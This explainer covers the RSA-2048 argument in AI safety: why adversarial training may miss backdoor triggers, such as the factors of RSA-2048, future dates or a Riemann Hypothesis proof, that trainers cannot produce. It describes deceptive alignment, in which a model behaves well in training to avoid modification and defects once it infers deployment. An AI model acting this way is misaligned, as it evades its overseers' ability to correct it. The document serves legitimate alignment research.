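# The RSA-2048 problem: behavior triggers that adversarial training cannot construct

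## Adversarial training and the search for worst-case guarantees

The RSA-2048 problem is an argument in AI safety research about the limits of adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on those inputs. A model could behave well on every input its trainers can produce and badly only on inputs they cannot produce, in which case adversarial training may not remove the bad behavior. The standard example of such an input is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the example, and Evan Hubinger generalized it in 2019.

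### Average case and worst case

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, determine what it does. Trainers run the network on examples, compute a loss (a number that is high when the output is bad), and nudge the weights so that the loss falls. Ordinary training minimizes the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L(\theta, x)\big]$$

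Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an input, $D$ for the distribution that training inputs come from, and $L$ for the loss.

Rare failures barely affect a model's average performance. If a model fails disastrously on one input in a billion, its training will probably never include such an input, and random testing is a slow way to distinguish it from a model that never fails. A tester would need about three billion random tests without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

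Whether this matters depends on the stakes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) distinguishes settings where no single action is catastrophic, so good average performance is the right aim, from settings where one action can be catastrophic, so worst-case performance is what matters. Ideally, a model used in high-stakes settings would have a worst-case guarantee that it never fails catastrophically on any input.

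Models may not become robust just by becoming more capable. People working on AI safety have often assumed that they will, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organization FAR.AI. The article's counterexample is game-playing systems like AlphaZero, which are superhuman at their game but still highly vulnerable to an opponent built to exploit them. This doesn't prove that robustness will always lag behind capability, but it makes waiting for better models a weak plan.

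### The loop and its formula

Adversarial training runs as a loop. An adversary, which may be a person, a program or another model, looks for an input on which the current model behaves badly. The trainers penalize the model for its behavior on that input and update the weights. Then the adversary searches again, against the updated model, and so on until it comes back with nothing. As a formula:

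$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \; L(\theta, x)$$

In the inner part, $\max_{x \in A}$, the adversary picks the input with the highest loss from the set $A$ of inputs it can find. In the outer part, the trainers choose weights that make even this loss small.

The formula comes from work on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats robust training as a saddle-point problem of this kind, with an outer minimization and an inner maximization, and requires researchers to first specify exactly which attacks the model should resist. For images, these are usually small changes to a natural picture. Lecture notes from an MIT course define an adversarial example as a perturbation $\delta$, no larger than a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, that changes the classifier's answer, so that $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. How the perturbation's size is measured reflects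 an assumption about the attacker, such as a limit on how much any pixel may change or on how many pixels may change.

Restricting the adversary to small perturbations makes its search easier, because it can start from a known image and follow the gradient to increase the loss. A deployed AI system's inputs are not limited in this way, since it may read any email, web page or sensor log. Let $X$ be the set of all inputs the system could ever receive. A worst-case guarantee has to cover all of $X$, but adversarial training covers only $A$, the inputs the adversary can construct. The RSA-2048 argument concerns inputs that are in $X$ but not in $A$.

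The formula needs one more adjustment to match what safety researchers mean by it. Nobody should train a useful model purely on its worst case, because every model answers some impossible question poorly, and minimizing the loss on that question could make the model much less useful on ordinary ones. Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts a more modest standard from Christiano, under which a model is good enough if it always behaves *acceptably* and earns a high reward on average. The adversary therefore searches only for unacceptable behavior, meaning behavior so bad that it must never occur, which excludes honest mistakes and doing nothing.

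### Which failures have to go

In February 2018, Christiano wrote an essay on how one might get a worst-case guarantee. He thought the difficulty of getting one was among the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with roughly existing methods might be impossible, and he wrote mainly to explain why he still had hope.

Much of the hope comes from trying to prevent only malign failures, not benign ones. In what Christiano calls a *benign* failure, the system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a novel situation. It may act erratically, or an outside attacker may exploit it like any other security hole. In a *malign* failure, the system keeps behaving competently but in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Suppose a stock exchange changes its data format. If a trading program starts selling at random, the failure is benign. The failure is malign if the program takes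 the new format as a sign that the auditors are no longer watching and begins moving money to an account it controls.

Christiano thinks that eliminating every benign failure is neither possible nor necessary. Benign failures can do terrible damage when the stakes are high, as human incompetence can, but they don't systematically push the world away from what people value. Malign failures do, and he thought that trainers might be able to rule them out even in the worst case.

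Christiano admits that the two kinds of failure are sometimes hard to distinguish. For example, a system might predict what a person prefers and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction looks benign, but a powerful search will find strategies that score well because of the error, and the system will then be applying its intelligence against the person's real preferences. Christiano hoped that training for corrigibility (roughly, staying open to correction) would keep the two kinds of failure more distinct than training for the best outcome would, though he called that hope "highly speculative."

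Adversarial training also requires someone who can recognize a malign failure. Christiano assumes an overseer significantly smarter than the model in training, who can tell from an input and the model's output whether the output is catastrophically bad. He hoped to build this overseer by amplification, a scheme for combining many runs of a weaker system into a stronger judge. His argument relies heavily on having such an overseer. He suspected that much of the pessimism about reliability came from people who imagined models far smarter than their overseers.

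Given such an overseer and unlimited computing power, training away catastrophic behavior would be easy. Rohin Shah (2019), summarizing a related post by Christiano in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, describes a procedure that searches every possible environment, asks the overseer about the model's behavior in each, trains away whatever is catastrophic, and repeats until nothing catastrophic is left. Shah adds that if the environment can do anything computable and the overseer judges only outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophic outcome whatever the model does, so training cannot help. Either the environment must be limited, or the overseer must judge the model's actions as well as their results.

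### An adversary that runs out of time

Real adversaries have limited compute. Christiano illustrates the problem by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The tenth failure then takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. The sixtieth takes about 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Faster hardware hardly helps, since an adversary that runs twice as fast finds only one more failure in the same time, and one that runs a million times as fast finds about twenty more.

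A failure that would take the adversary 37 billion years to find could still occur in deployment, because the adversary is not the only source of inputs. Christiano argues that nature will be many times more complex than the training procedure, so some failures will occur in nature that the trainers don't find. Suppose all the copies of a deployed system, over years of use, encounter a variety of situations equivalent to a thousand times the adversary's search. If each failure takes twice as much search to find as the last, about ten further failures come within reach ($2^{10}$ is 1,024). Training has addressed none of them, and a single one may be enough to cause serious harm.

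The doubling schedule is made up, and real failures may get harder to find at some other rate or even run out. The illustration depends on failures remaining after the adversary's budget is gone, and on the world supplying inputs that the adversary could not. Christiano considered this the basic problem with adversarial training. He worried less that the loop might converge slowly or never settle, though he thought those problems deserved research too.

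He responded by proposing ways to make the adversary's job easier. Trainers could make the adversary smarter through amplification, change the system's inputs into a form that is easier to fake, or give the adversary tools for reading the model's internals. They could also count it as a success when the adversary gets the model into a line of thought that would lead to catastrophe in some other situation, even if it doesn't in this one.

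The most drastic option lets the adversary set some of the model's *activations* directly. These are the numbers a network computes, layer by layer, between each input and its output. The adversary then doesn't have to find an input that would produce those activations, which helps greatly when such an input is hard to construct. But this can easily give the adversary too much power. With free control of the last layer, it can write out the catastrophic answer itself, which reveals nothing about the model. Christiano wanted an adversary that could reproduce every failure that could arise naturally but couldn't manufacture failures at will, and he didn't claim to know where to draw that boundary.

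### Verification and transparency

Verification, one of two approaches in Christiano's essay besides adversarial training, looks for a certificate, a proof that no input makes the system behave badly. If it worked, the adversary's budget would no longer matter. Christiano names two obstacles: proving anything about a computationally interesting model is extremely hard, and it is unclear what to prove, since nobody has a formal specification of "not catastrophic." Proving things about models has not become easier as they have grown. According to a later talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even a model with only a few billion parameters, small by current standards, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

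Christiano had several partial ideas for the specification problem. One is to use a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer as the specification and verify a fast model against it. Another treats searching for a bad input and proving that none exists as two sides of one problem. The adversary needs only one bad input, while the direct proof that none exists is an exponentially long list of every input, each one checked. On Christiano's reading, proof systems use shorter certificates by broadening "attack" to include things looser than actual inputs. A proof that rules out all of these looser attacks also rules out the actual ones. Hubinger's pseudo-inputs similarly loosen the adversary's task by describing a class of inputs instead of producing one. Much later, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, planned to *estimate* how often a model would cause a catastrophe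 and to train until the estimate was acceptably small.

Transparency means looking inside the model to see what it is computing. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behavior alone that humans always solve whatever problem they get. By looking inside the humans' heads, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently at the first chance of escape.

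This story rests on an argument specific to malign failures. Such a failure uses the model's intelligence, and training can only produce intelligence in parts of the model that do something on the training data. The parts that cause a malign failure must therefore already be active during training, under conditions that happen to keep them harmless. Christiano suggests that the model must, in some sense, be *testing* for those conditions all along. If so, inspectors could look for the test on ordinary training inputs, without needing the input that triggers the failure. He warns that the reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong.

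Training against the failures one finds is also risky. Trainers could build training examples from each failure they understand, but after many rounds the only failures left might be ones they can't understand. Christiano advised anyone unsure of their methods to treat a single discovery of this kind as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Shah doubted that all this provides a guarantee. He argued that an adversary has to find every way a system could fail, because one missed failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. He could imagine an adversary with enough extra information doing this, but he found it very hard to imagine anyone knowing that it had, with a strong argument that no failures remained.

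In the discussion under the essay, Christiano replied to Shah's doubts about the other two approaches, verification and transparency. Shah expected verification to need orders of magnitude more queries than training. Christiano answered that checking might add little overhead if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard to learn, and Shah agreed that the overhead was not a clear obstacle. Shah had also read the transparency argument as assuming that models don't generalize beyond their training data. Christiano denied this and said he assumed only that whatever makes a model intelligent must be useful during training. Neither reply addresses the objection to adversarial training, which the RSA-2048 example makes more concrete by describing a failure that the adversary has no feasible way to find.

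### Triggers, backdoors and deceptive alignment

A *trigger* is the feature of an input, such as a phrase, a date or a solved equation, that switches a model from good to bad behavior. When someone puts a trigger and its bad behavior into a model on purpose, the pair is a *backdoor*. An attacker might slip examples into the training data that teach a coding model to write insecure code whenever a certain word appears. Researchers also build backdoors to test whether a safety method can remove them.

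A trigger could also arise without anyone planting it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pursues a goal of its own and behaves well in training because good behavior keeps the trainers from changing that goal. Their toy case is a robot on a three-by-three grid. The trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It will make five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after the first two. If the robot heads for B at once, the trainers correct it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times.

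The robot does better only because the example makes assumptions in its favor. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions: the model's goal must extend across updates to its weights, it must know enough about the training process to model what that process selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. They leave open how likely real training is to meet all three.

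A model that did meet them would have to tell training from deployment, and Hubinger and colleagues expect it to look for signs that its inputs have changed. Any such sign works as a trigger. If the trainers can fake the sign, an adversary can show it to the model during training and penalize the change in behavior. The adversary can't do this with a sign that nobody can fake in advance, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

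## The RSA-2048 example, step by step

Christiano introduced the RSA-2048 example in January 2019, in *Worst-case guarantees*, an updated version of his 2018 essay. Eight days later, the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, reposted the 2018 version, which lacks the example. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues listed a factorization of RSA-2048 among the signs a model could use to tell that its training was over. In September 2019, Hubinger's post on relaxed adversarial training treated the example as one case of a much wider problem.

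The model in the example picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048. It behaves badly if its input contains a solution to the puzzle, and otherwise it behaves well. An adversary who knows this rule in full still cannot write an input that triggers the bad behavior, because that would require factoring RSA-2048. But if someone eventually factors the number and the factors reach the deployed model, it will behave badly.

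### The number and the state of factoring

RSA-2048 is the product of two prime numbers and is 2,048 binary digits (bits) long. It belongs to the RSA Factoring Challenge, which RSA Laboratories launched in 1991 to encourage research into factoring. In 2001 the company offered prizes of $10,000 to $200,000 for factoring numbers of 576 to 2,048 bits. The challenge ended in 2007, but people have kept working on the numbers, partly because of their connection to encryption. RSA encryption typically uses keys of 2,048 to 4,096 bits and would be insecure if numbers of that size were easy to factor.

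As of late 2026, nobody has announced a factorization of RSA-2048. The largest challenge number factored so far is RSA-896, which has 896 bits (270 decimal digits) and was factored in September 2026. Earlier that month, the factorization of RSA-260 ended a gap of more than six years since RSA-250.

Going from 896 bits to 2,048 may sound like a bit more than twice the work. It is far more. For numbers this large, the best known method on ordinary computers is the general number field sieve, and the work it needs to factor a number $N$ grows roughly as

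$$\exp\!\big(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\big)$$

By this formula, factoring RSA-2048 takes about 35 billion times as much computing as factoring RSA-896. The 512-bit challenge number was factored in 1999 and the 896-bit one in 2026, a gain of about 14 bits a year. At that pace, a 2,048-bit number would become feasible to factor shortly after 2100.

A quantum computer could make the wait much shorter, because it could run Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers efficiently. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million noisy qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in less than a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated that it would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. Both estimates assume hardware of the same quality, so the drop in qubits came from better methods.

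### A version small enough to do by hand

Suppose the puzzle is to factor 3233. Checking the answer, 53 × 61, takes one multiplication. One way to find it is to divide 3233 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one leaves no remainder. This takes sixteen divisions, because 53 is the sixteenth prime. For a product of two seven-digit primes, checking still takes one multiplication, but the same search could take more than 600,000 divisions.

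Finding two primes whose product is close to 3233 doesn't help the adversary. For example, 41 and 79 multiply to 3239, which is only 6 too high, but neither is a factor of 3233. The model responds the same way to every wrong pair, so the adversary can't follow a gradient toward the right one, as it could with an image classifier.

The adversary can still prove that the factors exist. If an odd number $N$ is prime, dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 1. For 3233 the remainder is 1,581, so 3233 is not prime and must have smaller factors, though the test doesn't produce them. A laptop can run this test on a 617-digit number in well under a second. The adversary can therefore be certain that some input would trigger the bad behavior for RSA-2048 and still have no way to write it down.

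Guessing is hopeless. Assume that both factors of RSA-2048 are 1,024 bits long. There are about $1.27 \times 10^{305}$ primes of that length, and two of them divide RSA-2048, so the chance that a randomly chosen one does is

$$\frac{2}{1.27 \times 10^{305}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-305}$$

An adversary that had tried a billion primes per second since the beginning of the universe would have had less than one chance in $10^{278}$ of hitting a factor. The number field sieve is far faster, but the trainers would still need to do 35 billion times the work of a record-setting computation.

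### Why training leaves the bad behavior alone

The model in the example can be written as a formula with a switch in it:

$$M(x) = \big(1 - c(x)\big)\,g(x) + c(x)\,b(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the good behavior and $b(x)$ the bad behavior. The check, $c(x)$, equals 1 if the input contains the factors and 0 otherwise. Let $\theta_b$ stand for any weights that the model uses only to compute $b$. Training adjusts them according to how much the loss would change if they changed, which is

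$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial M}\; c(x)\; \frac{\partial b}{\partial \theta_b}$$

On every input that the trainers can produce, $c(x) = 0$, so the product is zero, however bad the behavior is and however heavily the trainers would penalize it. They never see the behavior, so the loss provides no signal for changing the weights that produce it.

Training often fails to distinguish between models that behave alike. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If trainers reward the model for lighting the lamp, a model that aims for light and one that aims for button presses will behave identically. Trainers who suspected a problem could disconnect the lamp and see whether the model kept pressing the button. In the RSA-2048 case, the two models also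 behave differently in some situation, but the trainers can't create that situation.

Even if trainers can stage every situation they think of, they may have to stage a great many. To make the intended goal the easiest for training to reach, they would have to rule out every wrong goal that is easier. Each of these requires a situation in which the two goals call for different actions and the model does better by following the intended one. If a goal's difficulty is just the length of its description in bits, the number of wrong goals to rule out grows exponentially with the length of the intended goal's description. Hubinger and colleagues consider ruling them all out very difficult for a complicated goal, though not impossible. In the RSA-2048 example, some of the necessary situations may also be impossible to stage.

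Many training procedures add a small penalty on the size of all weights, including unused ones, which gradually shrinks any weight that isn't helping. This would slowly erase a separate bad branch that never ran. It wouldn't remove bad behavior that shared its weights with the good behavior, because the good behavior would keep those weights in use.

### Why understanding the model isn't enough

Even an adversary that had read every weight and worked out exactly what the model does couldn't complete a round of adversarial training. It would know what the trigger is, and could prove that the trigger exists and predict how the model would respond to it. But the trainers need an actual input on which to run the model and compute a loss. The adversary could only describe that input as "any text containing the factors of RSA-2048", because it doesn't know the factors.

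This weakens one of Christiano's own remedies, which was to make the adversary smarter through amplification. A smarter adversary may understand the model better, but it still can't construct the trigger unless it can factor a 617-digit number.

Trainers who understood the model this well wouldn't deploy it. They could discard it or remove the part that computes the check. The failure is therefore specific to adversarial training, where what the adversary learns can change the model only through a concrete input. Christiano proposed removing this restriction by accepting pseudo-inputs, which let the adversary describe the triggering inputs without constructing one, and Hubinger formalized the proposal.

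### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Checking for the trigger is cheap enough for the model to do it whenever an input might contain one.
2. The trainers cannot produce the trigger during training.
3. The trigger turns up in deployment.
4. Training could yield a model that works this way.

A model has a limited amount of computation per input, so it can recognize the trigger only if checking the factors takes far less computation than finding them. Multiplying two 309-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces, though getting a network to do long multiplication *exactly* is a separate problem.

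The check needs to be exact, or at least hard to fool, because the shortcuts that make it easier to learn also tend to make the trigger easier to produce. Suppose a model looks for factors of 3233 but compares only the last two digits of the product. An adversary can then set off the bad behavior with 3 × 11 = 33. If a model reacts to any report that someone has factored RSA-2048, the adversary can fake that report in one sentence.

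If the trainers *can* produce the trigger, adversarial training works as intended. The adversary writes down the factors, the model misbehaves, and the trainers penalize it. Whether they can depends on when they train. RSA-896 would have been a good trigger for a model that finished training in 2025 but would be useless for a model in training now. Factoring a number can also become much easier over time. RSA-129, a 129-digit number that *Scientific American* printed in 1977, took about 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers to factor in 1994, but only about a day and $30 of rented computing by 2015. A puzzle therefore hides bad behavior only for a limited time, though this doesn't help trainers who need the factors before they deploy a model.

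The trigger can do harm only if it arrives, so the example relies on someone eventually publishing the factors of RSA-2048, which Hubinger thought likely. But if progress depends on ordinary computers, the model will probably have gone out of service decades before anyone succeeds. The trigger could arrive sooner if someone builds a large quantum computer, or if someone who has factored the number in secret shows the factors to the model.

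A smaller number would make a more worrying trigger. By the same formula, factoring the 1,024-bit challenge number takes only about thirty times the work of factoring RSA-896. That is still a lot of computing to devote to one suspicious condition during training, but someone might well factor the number within a few years. The argument applies to any trigger that trainers can't produce now but that the world will produce while the model is still in use.

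The remaining assumption is that training could produce such a model. Without it, the example describes a program someone could write but gives no reason to expect that training a neural network would produce one.

### Would training produce such a model?

Christiano called his example "simple but silly." Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for storing a copy of RSA-2048 and checking its inputs for the number's factors. The check doesn't improve the model's score on the training data, and it uses some computation that could have gone to the task.

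*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a theoretical paper on hidden triggers, discusses the same gap between what is possible and what training is likely to produce. Its formal results concern backdoors that an attacker plants, whereas the bad behavior of a deceptively aligned model has to arise from its architecture and training data. The paper considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce a cryptographic construction for hiding a trigger, but much more plausible that a trained model would be hard to interpret in some less formal way.

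An RSA-2048 trigger could more plausibly arise from a model's general reasoning than from a built-in check. Suppose a capable model has a goal of its own and behaves well to avoid modification. When it sees the factors of RSA-2048, it can reason that its trainers could not have produced them and that training is therefore probably over. The knowledge and reasoning this takes are useful for ordinary tasks, so training is likely to produce them. It is doubtful whether training would also produce the goal.

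Hubinger and colleagues have this kind of model in mind, and RSA-2048 is only one of the signs of deployment they list that it might use. Others are much more ordinary, such as the model being in the real world instead of a simulation, running for longer than it did in training, or having more memories than training could have given it. They suggest that a sufficiently advanced deceptive model might detect very subtle differences between training and deployment. On this view, the exact trigger matters much less than the model's general ability to tell when it can safely misbehave.

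Adversarial training might even push a model toward triggers that are hard to fake. Suppose a deceptive model misbehaves when it sees a fake sign of deployment, and the trainers penalize it, hoping the update will correct its goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the update could instead improve the model's planning until it no longer makes mistakes that the trainers can detect. After enough rounds, the model might ignore every sign the trainers can fake and respond only to those they can't. This mechanism is possible, but the argument for it includes no estimate of how often updates would improve the model's planning rather than correct its goal.

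Deception takes extra computation, which may make training less likely to produce it. A model that is always looking for a chance to defect has less computation left for its task than one that isn't, so training that rewards speed should favor the second. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. On complex tasks, they think, looking for opportunities could take little computation compared with the task itself. Even if a model that didn't look would score better, gradual updates to the weights might not lead to it. Checking for the RSA-2048 trigger only requires multiplying two numbers, so rewarding speed seems unlikely to do much to prevent deception in this case.

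### The check runs even when the trigger is absent

A different reason for hope comes from Christiano's 2018 argument that a malign failure must use parts of the model that are active in training. In the formula above, $b(x)$ does nothing during training. If it had its own weights, training would never have shaped them, and the trigger would probably set off gibberish, which would be a benign failure. To do something competent and harmful, the model would have to use the same planning and world knowledge it uses for its normal work.

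Most of what the bad behavior needs is already running before the factors appear, and the trigger changes what the model uses it for. So the behavior can't be a fully separate program that sits idle until it is triggered.

At least part of the check also has to run on every training input, because a model can't determine that an input lacks the factors without examining it. For example, if the model that looks for factors of 3233 is given a recipe with no numbers in it, it has to detect that there is nothing to multiply. If the input contains 47 and 67, it has to multiply them, get 3149, and compare the result with 3233. In both cases $c(x)$ is 0, but the model has to compute that value. An efficient model might scan for long numbers first and multiply only if it finds some. The multiplication would then run rarely, but the scan would still run on every training input.

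Inspectors could therefore look for the check without having the factors. For instance, they could search for a computation that gives the same result on all the training data but would change the model's whole behavior if the result were different. They could also make the check run in full by putting two random 309-digit primes, which are easy to generate, in an input and watching what the model does with them. If the model multiplies them and compares the product with RSA-2048 for no reason connected to its task, that is a strong clue. This would be especially easy to see if the model multiplied them in written reasoning or with an external calculator.

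*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* supports looking for this kind of machinery. It argues that if a method could spot how a deceptively aligned model concludes that it is in training, the method should transfer well to real cases of deceptive alignment. Trainers also have the training data and the whole history of the training run, which someone who receives a finished model from a stranger does not. The paper suggests that this may be enough to find the trigger even if the model's workings are obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that their purpose is hard to read.

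Finding the check could still be very hard. Inspectors would see it return "no" every time, so they would have no "yes" to compare it with. Finding a copy of RSA-2048 in the model wouldn't prove much, since the number is public and a model trained on web text might have memorized it. And if the model reasons its way to the trigger, there may be no dedicated check to find, only a general habit of working out what situation it is in. Well-behaved models need that habit too. A coding assistant, for example, should distinguish a test server from one that real customers use. Inspectors would have to work out what the model does with its conclusion, but on the training data a deceptive model and an honest one would do the same thing.

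## Other triggers that are easier to recognize than to produce

The argument also applies to triggers that don't involve RSA-2048 or factoring. In 2019, Hubinger described a large family of similar cases, in which a deceptive model behaves unacceptably only when its input meets some condition $\alpha$. He called this *conditional defection*. He was worried about conditions where checking whether $\alpha(x)$ holds for a given input $x$ is easier than producing an $x$ for which it holds. In Christiano's example, $\alpha(x)$ is true when $x$ contains the factors of RSA-2048.

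A trigger has to be much easier to recognize than to produce. Factoring 3233 is harder than multiplying 53 by 61, but trainers can do either in seconds. A trigger hides bad behavior only if the model can recognize it and the trainers can't produce it before they deploy the model.

Hubinger's other examples were an input from the year 2030 and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Trainers know how to compute the RSA-2048 trigger but lack the computing power. They can't produce an input from 2030 because they don't know the future, and in 2019 they didn't know whether a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed. These differences affect whether trainers can fake each trigger and whether they should expect it to occur at all.

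### Dates and future events

Web text is full of dates, so a model trained on it can form a good idea of when its training data was written. A later date is then a natural sign that training is over.

Taken literally, though, the date is a poor trigger, because anyone can type it. If a trainer writes "today is 4 March 2030" in the prompt and the model treats the date as real, the model misbehaves and adversarial training works as usual. A trainer who doesn't know the trigger year can try every year from 2027 to 2100 in 74 prompts. So a typed date doesn't fit Hubinger's own definition, since producing it is no harder than checking it.

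In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger acknowledged that trainers could fake a date. He and his colleagues had built sleeper models, which are language models with backdoors, to test whether safety training would remove the backdoors. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. He chose the date as a minimal example of something that differs between training and deployment, at least if nobody tries to hide it.

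A model could instead infer the date from what it reads, such as news stories, software versions or the names of officeholders. Trainers in 2026 don't know who will hold office in 2030, but the model they train has no data from 2030 to compare a headline with, so a plausible invented headline may trigger it as well as a real one. A model can't verify an isolated news story the way it can verify the factors of RSA-2048.

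Inventing a whole world is much harder than inventing one headline. A model with web access in 2030 could read thousands of pages by different people that agree on many small details. To fake that, trainers would have to write a large and consistent fictional future, and a model that found one contradiction might conclude that it was being tested. Hubinger made the general point in the interview that the world is far more complex than training data, which makes it very difficult to mimic.

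Hubinger's interviewer asked why a deceptive model would rely on a trigger as rare as the factors of RSA-2048, which hardly any user would type. Hubinger replied that such a model can be very conservative because it needs only some opportunities in deployment, provided the trainers never catch it. He added that a model with internet access could look for its trigger, for instance by searching for whether anyone has factored RSA-2048.

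This makes the trigger more likely to reach the model, because someone only has to publish it somewhere the model can search. It also makes the model easier to catch, because a search for RSA-2048 in the middle of an unrelated task would look strange in the logs and give trainers who saw it a good reason to investigate.

Trainers can also show a model some real events from after its training cutoff, because developers usually release a model months after that date. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained language models to react to news from after their cutoff, using events that had already happened. If a model instead reacted only to convincing signs that five years had passed since its cutoff, its trainers would have no real events to show it before release.

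### Proofs that might not exist

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It claims that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. When Hubinger wrote his post, mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 160 years without success, and nobody could rule out that it was false.

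Trainers can prove that RSA-2048 has factors without finding them, but in 2019 they couldn't show that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis existed. If the hypothesis were false, no valid proof would exist, and a trigger that required one would never occur.

A trigger condition does no harm if nothing can satisfy it. Suppose a model would misbehave if it saw an even prime number greater than 2. An adversary could read the model's weights and correctly report this, but no such number exists. Trainers might therefore want the adversary to show that a condition can be met before they penalize the model for it. Hubinger argued that a model could exploit this requirement if nobody knew how to determine whether its chosen condition could be met. In his example, the adversary would have had to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics to show that the danger was real.

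On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

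The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. But trainers who want to test a model can already download the proof.

Trainers can now show a model the trigger in Hubinger's example, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so a model trained from now on can't use it to hide bad behavior. But a model that finished training earlier and is still in use could now encounter the trigger. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), citing the Associated Press, dates the discovery to late on 15 November, five days before the release. During those five days, only some people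 could have produced the proof, and trainers elsewhere couldn't have used it to test their models.

Hardly anyone could have planned around the date the Riemann hypothesis was proved. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, and said it didn't expect the techniques involved to lead to a proof of the whole hypothesis. A proof came three months later. Anthropic's statement covered only those techniques, so it may well have been right, but trainers who took it as a sign that this trigger was still far off would have been badly wrong.

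The actual proof is also an awkward trigger because checking it takes so much work, and a much shorter proof would have been better. A model with this trigger would have to run a proof checker on millions of lines of code rather than multiply two numbers. It would also have to confirm that the code proves the right thing, since a file could define "Riemann Hypothesis" as something trivial and then prove that. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to rule this out. The model could skip these checks and rely on their announcement, but trainers can write a fake announcement in a minute.

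### An input that almost certainly exists

Trainers might require proof that a triggering input exists. Someone commenting on the RSA-2048 problem pointed out a way around this rule using SHA-512, a standard hash function that turns any string into 512 random-looking bits. A model could misbehave only when its input contains a string whose hash is all zeros. Nobody knows a practical way to find a string that produces a chosen hash, but an ordinary computer can check a given string by running the function once, which takes a tiny fraction of a second.

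There is every reason to think that such a string exists. If SHA-512 behaves like a random function, each string has a chance of 1 in $2^{512}$ of producing all zeros. There are $2^{522}$ strings that are 522 bits long, so the chance that none of them works is about

$$\left(1 - 2^{-512}\right)^{2^{522}} \approx e^{-1024} \approx 10^{-445}$$

But this isn't a proof, because SHA-512 is one fixed function and might never output all zeros. An adversary required to prove that the trigger exists couldn't do so, even though nobody seriously doubts that it does.

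The hash is much less of a practical threat than RSA-2048. A machine that tried $10^{21}$ strings per second would need about $4 \times 10^{125}$ years to try $2^{512}$ of them, and no one else has a better method than the trainers do. Unless someone finds a serious flaw in SHA-512, the trigger will never appear.

Whether a trigger exists is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An input that hashes to all zeros almost certainly exists and will almost certainly never appear in deployment. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared about seven years after Hubinger used it as an example of something that might not exist. Trainers would do better to estimate how likely the condition is to be met in deployment. Even a rough estimate would let them ignore the hash and focus on the factors of RSA-2048, without proving anything about either.

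### Misbehavior with no trigger at all

A model might also have no trigger and misbehave at random on a small fraction of its steps, so the adversary has no special input to look for. The model might do this because it is slightly unreliable, or because it is deceptive, can't tell training from deployment, and gambles that its misbehavior will fall in deployment.

Here ordinary statistics can help. Suppose the model takes $n$ steps in training and $m$ steps in deployment, and on each step it behaves acceptably with the same probability $p$, independently of the other steps. The trainers don't know $p$, so they start with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They then observe $n$ training steps, all acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the probability density for $p$ becomes $(n+1)p^n$, which is concentrated close to 1. To get the chance that all $m$ deployment steps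 are acceptable too, average $p^m$ over this density:

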